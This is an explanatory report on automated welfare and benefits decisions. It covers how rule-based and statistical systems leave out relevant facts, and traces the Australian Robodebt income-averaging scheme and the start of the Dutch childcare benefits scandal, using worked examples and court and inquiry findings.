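# What automated welfare and benefits systems left out of their decisions, and what that means for AI that allocates help

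## How a benefits decision becomes a calculation

Governments decide who receives a pension, a student grant or help at home, how much each person gets, and who must pay money back. Officials once made these decisions one file at a time. In many countries, software now makes them, or does most of the work before an official opens the file. An *allocation system* is any procedure, run wholly or partly by software, that makes such a decision. Some are very large. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014, in a scheme with just under two million claimants, and that they decide about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns submitted in the Netherlands each year.

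The child benefit software does arithmetic on a few registered facts, such as a child's age, and hardly anyone would call it artificial intelligence. Several of the best-known failures were just as simple. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts by dividing a yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal a rule required repayment of a whole benefit over small errors. Neither calculation needed machine learning, the family of methods in which a computer derives its own rules from examples. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers campaigns against 40 algorithms, in welfare and elsewhere, ranging from hand-coded rules to learned models.

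### The steps of a decision

Teresa, an invented claimant, is a 58-year-old school canteen cook whose kidney disease keeps her from working full time, so she applies for an income-tested illness benefit.

The calculation starts with the law. For example, a statute might grant 400 dollars a fortnight to people whom a doctor certifies as partly unfit for work, and subtract 50 cents for every dollar they earn above 100. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) point out in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that a law in this if-then form is easier to put into software than one that only lists the interests an official must weigh. Anything the legislature omits from the conditions, or expressly excludes, is left out of the decision before anyone considers Teresa's case.

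Next the agency collects facts. Teresa fills in an online form, and the agency takes her earnings from the tax authority and her address from the municipality. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, agencies without a shared definition still reused one another's data if their definitions were roughly the same. They mostly did not check the data and relied on citizens to report errors. This step leaves out any fact that no question covers, and a fact's meaning can change when it moves between registers.

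Then a rule or a score turns the facts into a result. If Teresa earns 300 dollars in a fortnight, the software computes 400 − 0.5 × (300 − 100) and pays her 300 dollars. Nothing outside that formula can affect the payment. Someone, possibly a programmer, also had to decide what counts as earnings, such as whether to include back pay. Bovens and Zouridis note that Dutch software for student travel expenses applied one reading of the Student Finance Act, and the administrative court did not accept that reading.

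If the agency's notice gives only a figure, Teresa can learn little about what went into it, and a claimant who cannot see which facts counted will have trouble noticing that one is missing. Sometimes claimants get no notice. When a Dutch child turns 6 or 12, the entitlement changes, and the parents receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines at first left its telephone number off its penalty notices.

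Finally, Teresa may appeal, and often a person looks at her case only then. An appeal can bring back a lost fact, but only if she knows to raise it and the law lets the reviewer use it. Zouridis and colleagues observe that rules detailed enough for software also leave judges less discretion. Even if Teresa wins, the withdrawn decision may stay on her record. In the systems these researchers examined, nobody could delete such a decision once it had become a code in the database; staff could only attach a note that it was wrong.

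Agencies can use software at almost any of these points. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, lists systems that gather facts, summarise a case, recommend a decision or make it.

### Fixed rules, formulas and risk scores

A *fixed rule* determines Teresa's benefit. People wrote both its conditions and its numbers, and the software only applies them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes what can go wrong with such software, including bugs, policy mistranslated into code, and evidence the software has no field for. The chapter notes that none of these faults comes from machine learning.

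A *statistical formula* looks just as simple, but its numbers come from data. An agency that provides home care might conduct a *needs assessment*, a structured interview, and convert the answers into hours of care or a funding level. The formula could be hours = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where each x is an answer and each b is a weight. A statistician might choose the weights that best reproduce the hours officials awarded to past claimants. The formula then misses whatever those officials overlooked, and it also leaves out circumstances that were too rare in the past cases to be given a weight.

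A *risk score* ranks cases by how likely they are to contain error or fraud. Officials can set the criteria by hand, as the Dutch tax authority did with its fraud-risk rules, or a machine-learning program can derive them from past cases. The score can determine whose file an investigator opens without changing the amount of anyone's benefit.

A learned score needs a target to predict, and the target is often a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* recounts a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had it predict the cost of each patient's treatment as a stand-in for need. Treating Black patients cost less than treating other patients who were just as ill, so the software underestimated how much Black patients would gain from the programme. The chapter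 adds that the health system may have cared about cost all along, in which case the goal was at fault and a better proxy would not have fixed the problem. Having to name a target does at least open the aim to debate, whereas hand-written rules can leave it unstated. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang in which housing authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why.

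### Discretion and override

Teresa's statute leaves nothing to judgement, but many others leave room for it. *Discretion* is the legal power to choose between outcomes after considering the person's circumstances, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to look for it in phrases such as "the decision-maker may". An *override* is a person's power to replace the software's result with another. An official may have discretion under the statute but no way to use it on screen, or may be able to change the result on screen but have no legal power to depart from the rule.

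Official guidance in Australia advises caution about automating discretionary decisions. *Automated decision making* (2025), a note from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's legislation, states that the risk of automating a decision rises with the amount of human cognition it requires. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before they automate any discretion. The concern is that code fixes in advance how much each circumstance counts, when under the law an official should decide that in each case.

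Dutch student grants show how officials can lose their discretion without anyone abolishing it. According to Bovens and Zouridis, the officials who awarded grants once knew most of their students, sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing, and based each grant on the student's own situation. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print letters. But standard letters required standard categories of decision, which required standard assessments, which in turn determined what information to collect. By the early 1980s the officials were mostly pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 statute then set out the assessment in elaborate detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officers who had judged them. About a decade later, students began entering the data themselves. The choices had passed to the designers who turned the law into code, without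 any explicit debate about whether this was desirable.

Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that a front-line official could soften a rule for one person, but softening a coded rule means redesigning the system.

### Four ways to leave a consideration out

An *omitted consideration* is a fact about a person that bears on what they should receive but has no effect on the decision. Facts are omitted for different reasons, and Teresa's case includes an example of each.

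An agency may never collect a relevant fact. Teresa pays a neighbour to drive her to dialysis, but the form has no question about what treatment costs her. An agency cannot ask about everything, and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that decision makers may stop gathering information when the burden of getting more far outweighs the benefit. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* responds that claimants can often volunteer the missing fact with little effort, so a process with no place for it may fail Schauer's own test.

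An agency may also collect a fact and give it no weight. The agency asks for Teresa's rent on its form because it compiles housing statistics. The formula doesn't include rent, so she receives the same 300 dollars whether rent takes a fifth of her income or most of it.

Sometimes the law forbids officials from considering a person's circumstances. Suppose Teresa reports some extra shifts nine days late because she was in hospital, and the statute cancels a fortnight's payment for any late report, whatever the reason. An official who reads the hospital's letter and believes it must still cancel the payment. Real statutes work this way. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis write that the law no longer permitted this under the system that replaced criminal proceedings in 1990.

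In the remaining case, someone knows the fact but has no power to act. Suppose the statute did contain a *hardship clause*, a provision that lets an official depart from a rule when applying it would be unreasonably harsh. *Hardship* means the harm a decision does to a particular person's health, housing, family or finances. Teresa tells the help desk that she will lose her flat without the payment. The clerk believes her, and the law would allow an exception, but the clerk's job is to explain decisions, and the software gives him or her no way to override them.

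These faults need different repairs. Accounting for the dialysis trips requires a new question and a weight for the answer. The rent problem requires a new formula, the late report requires an amendment to the statute, and the help desk needs some authority. If the statute is harsh, a better questionnaire gives the agency more information about people but doesn't make their treatment less harsh.

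### Why agencies automate

Agencies have good reasons to automate, most obviously to save time. Korea's workers' compensation agency automated 14 processes and saved an average of 26 minutes a claim, a total equal to the yearly work of 41 full-time staff, according to International Labour Organization figures cited by eTrade for all, an international development partnership. Backlogs can also draw staff away from checking decisions. In 2016 the US Social Security Administration cut back two of its five quality reviews of disability hearings because it needed the staff to speed up claims.

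Automation can also help people get benefits they would otherwise miss. The OECD's *Harnessing artificial intelligence in social security* lists complicated procedures and scattered data among the obstacles Europeans face in getting pensions, family allowances and disability benefits. Dutch parents face few of these obstacles when they claim child benefit. The municipality registers the birth, the data go to the benefits agency, and in a standard case the parents only check an application that the agency's system has already prepared.

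Human officials have also treated applicants unequally. The Dutch grants office that rang its students to ask how they were gave girls less than boys, on the ground that a girl could sew her own clothes. Its head once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. The GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined appeals that judges decided between 2007 and 2015. After allowing for differences between claimants, judges and hearing offices, the auditors found that a typical claim's chance of an award could be as much as 46 percentage points higher with a lenient judge (at the 95th percentile) than with a strict one (at the 5th). Officials called such variation unsurprising, given the complexity of the cases and the discretion judges have. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help a claimant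 assigned to a strict judge. As of January 2026 the Social Security Administration still published no measure of how consistent its judges are.

In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) used differences in how often examiners approve claims to estimate that 23 percent of applicants to the US disability insurance programme were on the margin of entry. For these applicants, the choice of examiner at the initial stage, before any appeal, can determine whether they receive benefits.

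Software applies the same rule to everybody and, as Bovens and Zouridis remark, does not take into account what an official might see from the window, such as who came by car. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (programs that encode specialists' rules) fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily.

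Consistency is only a partial defence of automation, though. Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* (2026), argues that processing everyone the same way is unfair to people whose needs do not fit the standard categories, and that front-line workers use judgement because rules are always incomplete. Evidence from Dutch disability insurance supports both Davy and the case for automation. An algorithm there proposes jobs that an applicant could still do, and Garcia-Gomez (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, found that assessors rejected some of these jobs because of facts the algorithm lacked. They did so more readily for lower-wage applicants, whose benefits also depended more on which assessor decided the case.

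*The new machinery of government* (2021), a report by the New South Wales Ombudsman, the state's complaints watchdog, says automation can bring most of these gains but warns agencies not to assume it will. The Ombudsman was prompted to write it by a state revenue office that used software to take unpaid fines from the bank accounts of people, many of whom were already in financial difficulty. After a series of complaints, the office changed the system to take account of hardship. Without complaints, harm of that kind is easy to miss in a budget. Dedyaev points out that an agency can count the money it saves and the violations it detects within a single budget cycle, but showing that it prevented a crisis is much harder.

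## Australia's Robodebt: yearly income spread over the wrong weeks

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government demanded welfare money back from hundreds of thousands of people, using a calculation that had no basis in law. The scheme had several official names, but the public called it Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink offices that pay benefits, designed and operated it. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation. Most of the public evidence about how it worked comes from a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Catherine Holmes led the commission, which reported in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a law blog post, reproduces much of the report's overview.

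Counts of the scheme's size differ. In 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*). The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them (ZDNet, *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*). A later count in *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) is higher, at 794,000 debts and 526,000 people.

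### From a tax record to a debt collector

Unemployment and student payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients who work report their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight. Employers also reported each worker's pay to the tax office, but could give a single total for the financial year. Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years before Robodebt. When they didn't match, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

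Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the steps that came after it. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from the 2010–11 to 2012–13 financial years, and officials expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion. The plan could save that much only if staff did almost no work on the files.

A person whose records didn't match received a letter, by post or in an online government inbox, with an instruction to explain the difference online. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter so that people would have to use the website. The earnings in question were several years old, and many of the letters went to addresses the recipients had since left or inboxes they no longer checked.

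Those who did log on saw an employer's name, an amount and a period. Many confirmed the amount because it matched what they had earned that year. The screen did not tell them how the software would use their answer. Human Services had not tested the screens on users. The system also sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

If the person confirmed the figure, didn't respond or gave an explanation the department didn't accept, the software divided the income the employer had reported evenly across the fortnights in the reported period. This is called *income averaging*. In any fortnight when the averaged amount was more than the person had declared, and high enough to reduce the benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.

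To clear an alleged debt, people had to produce payslips or bank statements. Lawyers call this a *reversed burden of proof*: the person must disprove the agency's claim, when the agency should have to prove it. The Law Society Journal's *Bringing robo-debts before the law* cites a 1984 Federal Court decision, McDonald, under which Centrelink, not the alleged debtor, must prove any debt it raises. Because an alleged debt carries a stigma, the agency also needs stronger evidence than in an ordinary civil claim.

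The debt notice gave a sum without explaining it. Human Services added a 10 percent "recovery fee" as a penalty for failing to report a change in income, though the only evidence of that failure was the averaged income.

People still on benefits repaid their debts through deductions from their fortnightly payments. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment plan, and debt collectors pursued those who didn't respond. The department could also take tax refunds and savings. The Royal Commission found that computers issued the vast majority of these seizure notices, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Some people feared an order barring them from leaving the country until they paid.

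Averaging became the usual method, although officials described it as a last resort for people who had failed to supply better information. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, Human Services had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had put through the online system.

### The arithmetic

Daniel, a hypothetical warehouse worker, earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. He then loses his job and receives unemployment benefit from January to June. He correctly declares no earnings for those 13 fortnights. His employer reports the A$26,000 to the tax office and gives the whole financial year as the period. The software divides the total by 26 and assigns him earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year.

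Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. The reduction for an income of A$1,000 is

0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = 75 + 447.60 = A$522.60.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
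| Receiving benefit? | No | Yes |
| True overpayment per fortnight | None | A$0 |
| Overpayment after averaging | None | A$522.60 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$6,793.80, and the 10 percent fee raises the demand to A$7,473.18. These thresholds are illustrative. The supposed overpayment would vary with the rates in force and could not exceed the benefit itself, but Daniel would owe nothing under any of those rates.

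If the employer had entered July to December as the period, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight Daniel worked and found no debt. The result depended on dates that employers entered for tax purposes, and they were allowed to enter the whole financial year.

Even with correct dates, averaging could create false debts. A casual worker who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should get no benefit in the first and full benefit in the second. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight, and so treats A$522.60 of the second payment as a debt, although the worker was entitled to all of it.

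Daniel's circumstances were common. Deanna Amato, whose court case forced the government to concede the point, had worked full time for the first six months of a financial year and then studied on Austudy, a student payment. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, examined the department's data in his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) and summarised the results on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy. Among recipients who had any income, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The figure was around 5 percent for unemployment benefit and Austudy, and between 5 and 10 percent for parenting payments.

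More than 80 percent of the people with variable incomes had periods when their income was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their own average. Many were also on benefits for only part of the year. In 2015–16 about 500,000 people joined the main unemployment payment, then called Newstart, and 325,000 left it. Whiteford points out that governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Averaging therefore worked worst for people who had taken the kind of work that governments encouraged.

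### What the scheme left out

The most important omission was the timing of earnings, which the department already had on record. People had reported their income to Centrelink each fortnight, as the law required, but the scheme disregarded those reports when they disagreed with an average of yearly income. The Social Security Act did not require this, since it based entitlement on actual fortnightly income so that people would get help in the fortnights when they earned little.

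The scheme also ignored why a person might have no evidence. Human Services' website had advised recipients to keep payslips for six months, but the department was now asking for payslips from up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed and others were unhelpful. Some people had left on bad terms, or didn't want a former boss to know they had been on welfare. The department had the legal power to get the records from employers itself and had routinely used it in the old reviews.

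The software counted a failure to reply against people in the same way whether they had no good answer, were ill, had no internet access or had never received the letter. As a partial safeguard, staff could place a vulnerability marker on a person's file, which was supposed to exclude them from the scheme or get them extra help. But staff applied the markers inconsistently and many lapsed, according to Schneider's summary for the advocacy group Economic Justice Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A marker with a set expiry date can lapse while the person is still ill.

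Some employees could see the errors but had no authority to correct them. In January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. A summary of the complaint in the Self Employed Australia extracts includes the allegation that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence a person or employer had already supplied.

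Some recipients had been overpaid. Irregular pay is hard to report when an employer's pay cycle doesn't match Centrelink's fortnightly reporting period, and honest mistakes were fairly common. But the Commission doubted that many of these debts were large enough to justify disrupting people's lives years later. Nobody knows how many of the debts the department recovered were too small, once checked against payslips, to cover the cost of collecting them.

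### The harm

People took out loans, used credit cards or drew on their retirement savings to pay, according to findings reported by the magazine Information Age. The Commission believed that some people had paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debt. People who did disprove a debt spent a great deal of time doing so. At the end of 2016, newspapers reported on families who opened a debt notice at Christmas and people who first heard of a debt from a collector.

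Some of the people the department pursued died by suicide. Information Age describes two young men whose debts are known to have contributed to their deaths, and the BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the Commission knew of at least three deaths. The mothers of two men, aged 28 and 22, gave evidence. The Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths. A suicide rarely has a single cause, and Suicide Prevention Australia's *Media statement Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that the scheme contributed to immense distress and hardship, which made the risk factors for suicide worse.

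The evidence about how officials reacted is firmer. The Commission wrote that the deaths may have led the department to review the individual cases, but they never led it to review how it raised debts. After the 28-year-old died in January 2017, senior officials tried to separate his death from the department's actions, according to AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*. The minister, Alan Tudge, wrote to the man's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively".

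### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers inside Social Services advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A policy adviser warned separately that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015, Human Services sent ministers a document noting that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services, agreed that officials should develop it further. The proposal that reached a cabinet committee in March no longer mentioned averaging. It falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change and that no legislation was needed.

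The online system went into full operation in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the old reviews had covered in a year. Complaints followed at once. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, Wilkie (2023), a member of parliament, recalls that many of his constituents were distressed and that he alerted ministers and the Ombudsman in 2016. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister to explain why averaging gave wrong results. In the Commission's view, the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at this point.

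The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017 and asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion, which cited no statute or case, that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns, although it had not. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical faults but said he was satisfied that the rules behind the system reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers cited his report to anyone who questioned the scheme.

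Meanwhile, a few recipients were winning challenges to their debts before the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed federal decisions. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging and about 114 accepting it in the circumstances. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who then sat on the tribunal, held that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The department did not attend the hearing, and its written submissions did not address whether averaging was lawful.

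None of these rulings stopped the scheme. First-tier hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. An appeal to the second tier would usually have led to a published ruling, but the department never appealed. Kyrou quotes internal advice from May 2018 against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Human Services corrected the debts of the people who had won but kept averaging everyone else's income. In later cases, it did not mention the decisions against it. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had not read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme.

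Few people got as far as the tribunal. It dealt with five in every 10,000 of the unlawful debts, according to Carney in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023). To appeal, a recipient had to work out from an unexplained notice what had gone wrong, and then feel able to take on a government department. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes Murphy's later finding that the government could have spared people much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

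Carney then made the argument in public in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (April 2018), which asked whether the government was avoiding appeals because it expected to lose. A tribunal member relied on Carney's published criticisms in another ruling against averaging, and that ruling prompted Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018, the firm provided draft advice that the department could not use averaged tax data to determine entitlement. Officials left the advice in draft and did not act on it.

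Federal Court challenges ended the practice. In 2019 a woman named Masterton asked the court to review her debt, and the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer reported. The government then settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone, and a class action began the same day.

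### Compensation and blame

In 2020 the government cancelled the debts that averaging had produced and promised refunds to those who had paid. That November it settled the class action for a further A$112 million, and Justice Murphy approved the settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then uncovered new evidence of what officials had known. It made 57 recommendations, including independent scrutiny of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. In 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed against their own 2020 settlement.

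On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, which requires the government to pay another A$475 million in compensation, or A$548.5 million including legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), so the compensation averages about A$3,800 each. *New robodebt class action settlement*, a notice from Services Australia, which succeeded Human Services, schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028. In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill exempting the payments from welfare income tests and other deductions. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. Officials had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

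The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet submission. Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators found no corrupt conduct by Morrison, former Human Services secretary Kathryn Campbell, Human Services chief counsel Annette Musolino, or Catherine Halbert.

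Nobody will face prosecution as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission sent neither case to prosecutors because its findings were made on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court applies, and because the law does not allow prosecutors to use key admissions from the inquiry. The inquiry covered only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. The four other findings mean that these officials' conduct was not corrupt under the legislation, and they do not contradict the Royal Commission's criticism of how the scheme was run.

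### Was the software to blame?

The Royal Commission's findings support two explanations of the harm. According to Information Age, the commission called automation and the removal of human intervention "a key factor in the harm" and warned that more sophisticated AI could do more damage. It also described a failure of government. Carney stresses this second explanation, a massive failure of public administration and political leadership that automation made faster and larger.

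There is a strong case that the software did not make the scheme unlawful. Human Services ran a manual version in 2015, before the online system opened, and its staff also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a person didn't reply. A clerk with a calculator would have reached the same A$6,793.80 for Daniel. People drafted the misleading cabinet proposal, left the Clayton Utz advice unfinished and decided against appealing to the tribunal. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and senior managers measured success by the number of reviews they completed and the money they saved.

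Automation helps explain why Robodebt had so many victims. The department had averaged income before 2015, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their actual earnings. An officer who must read each file can handle only a limited number of cases, and sometimes learns from a phone call that the person was a student for half the year. Robodebt removed both that limit and the phone call, and its expected savings depended on removing them.

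Adding staff was not enough to fix Robodebt. When the online system failed, Human Services brought in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, but it kept raising debts based on averaged income until November 2019. Officers under the old system had protected recipients because they were required to look for evidence of a debt and had the power to get it. Staff who had to work from the averaged figure could protect recipients much less.

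Changing the law could have made the scheme legal without making it any fairer. Social Services had said in 2015 that averaging needed legislation, and the Commission thought such legislation would have met strong opposition because it would have changed the basis on which people had received their benefits years earlier. If Parliament had passed it anyway, Daniel would have received the same bill for the months when he had no income, and the tribunal would have had far less room to set it aside.

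## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: small errors and total repayment

The Australian government gave up income averaging once a case reached the Federal Court, but the highest Dutch administrative court sided with the government for most of the 2010s. It upheld demands that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit because they could not prove they had paid a small part of the cost. The resulting scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021. The main public account is *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a report by a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, which questioned ministers and senior officials under oath.

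### An advance on an estimate

The benefit dates from 2005 and pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Toeslagen, the benefits arm of the tax authority, pays it out and reclaims it, while the Ministry of Social Affairs is responsible for the policy. About 583,000 households received it in 2020, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen: De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The share the state pays depends on income. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts it at up to 96 percent for the poorest families and 33.3 percent for high earners. Parents must pay the rest, which Dutch officials call the "own contribution".

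A parent applies with an estimate of the year's income, the hours of care and the hourly rate. Toeslagen then pays an advance, usually before checking the details. After the year ends, it calculates the final amount and reclaims any excess. Until 2011 its computers were too limited to check claims before payment, so it could question a claim up to five years later, long after the parent had passed the money on to a nursery or childminder.

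Parents could make mistakes in many ways. Those who used a childminder needed a written contract signed by the parent, the childminder and the childminding agency, and all three had to sign again if the hourly rate changed. Parents also had to pay every bill in full, soon after the care took place, and be able to prove it. The poorest families received the largest advances, so they risked having to repay the most.

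In 2004, while the benefits law was still a bill, the Council of State advised the government to include a hardship clause. The cabinet refused. It argued that Toeslagen would have to work like a machine to handle so many payments, and that exceptions would disrupt the process. Members of parliament considered adding the clause themselves but did not pursue it, and the law had no hardship clause until after the scandal.

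### The all-or-nothing rule

Under the all-or-nothing approach, as the Dutch came to call it, a parent who could not prove they had paid all of the year's childcare costs had no right to any benefit for that year. Toeslagen set the benefit to zero and reclaimed the entire advance.

Take Esther, an invented single mother whose childcare costs €20,000 a year. The state covers 90 percent, so she receives €18,000 in advances and has to find €2,000 herself. She pays all her bills, but she paid €500 of them in cash and has no receipt. She can therefore prove costs of €19,500. A proportionate settlement would give her 90 percent of that amount:

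0.90 × 19,500 = €17,550, so she repays 18,000 − 17,550 = €450.

| | All or nothing | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Costs she can prove | €19,500 | €19,500 |
| Benefit for the year | €0 | €17,550 |
| Amount she must repay | €18,000 | €450 |
| What childcare costs her in the end | €20,000 | €2,450 |

The strict rule makes her debt 40 times as large. The debt also doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so Esther would owe the same €18,000 if she had lost receipts for €5,000. Toeslagen overlooked only rounding differences. In one real case, a parent had paid €11,775.56 of the €11,891 due for 2013, and Toeslagen set the whole year's benefit to zero because of the €115.44 shortfall, about 1 percent. In April 2019 the court ruled that this gap was too small to count against her. A government advisory committee chaired by the former minister Piet Hein Donner found that a parent could also easily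 lose the entire year's benefit over a missing signature, one missing payslip or a faulty record of hours for a single week.

No statute spelled out this rule, and the Tweede Kamer committee found no sign that the legislature had intended it. In 2009 Toeslagen asked the state's lawyer whether it could set the benefit to zero when a parent had not paid their own contribution. The lawyer replied that Toeslagen could set a lower benefit, should judge each case individually, and had room to make a proportionate award. He called the strict reading merely arguable. Toeslagen, which regarded these parents as fraudsters, chose the strict reading and went to court to have it confirmed.

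One argument for total repayment is that it deters false claims. If Toeslagen reclaims only the excess when it catches a parent claiming for more care than she buys, she has lost nothing by trying, and if it never checks, she keeps the money. But Esther's penalty is the same whether she lied or lost a receipt, and it grows with the size of her benefit. A fine for deliberate false claims would also deter people, and an official would first have to show that the claim was deliberate.

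### Why the courts agreed

Appeals went to the judicial arm of the Council of State, which is separate from the arm that had recommended a hardship clause. The Childcare Act tied the benefit to care provided under a written agreement. The court reasoned that a parent who could not show they had paid everything the agreement required had not bought care on the agreed terms, and so had no entitlement. On that reasoning, the whole advance became an overpayment, and under Article 26 of the general benefits law a person owes a reclaimed amount in full.

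Dutch law also has a general principle of proportionality. Article 3:4 of the General Administrative Law Act requires officials to weigh the interests involved and forbids harm out of proportion to a decision's purpose, but it does not apply where another statute leaves no room for weighing. The court held that the benefits laws left no such room. When a woman told the court in 2013 that the repayment was doing her serious financial damage, it answered that Toeslagen had no power to waive the debt. The law professor S.E. Zijlstra, who analysed the rulings for the parliamentary committee, stresses that the judges did not apply the proportionality test at all, rather than applying it leniently.

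After the first rulings, Toeslagen and the court each relied on the other. At the end of 2012 the responsible state secretary, Frans Weekers, wanted to make one group of parents pay only their missing contributions. The court then upheld a full reclaim in another case, and his officials told him that the law now left no alternative. In 2016 Toeslagen told the court that the law did not allow a proportionate award. It also opposed accepting proof of perhaps 95 percent of the costs as sufficient, because it thought any such threshold would be arbitrary and parents would adjust their behaviour to it. The court agreed that the law did not allow a proportionate award, and 46 of its later rulings cite that decision.

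Few legal scholars objected to the all-or-nothing rulings. Zijlstra found only two authors who had criticised them before October 2019: a tax adviser in 2018 and the law professor Michiel Scheltema in 2019. M.E. González Pérez, a lawyer who represented parents, later pointed to more humane lower-court judgments since 2013 and blamed Toeslagen. Zijlstra replied that those judgments did not change the highest court's hard line.

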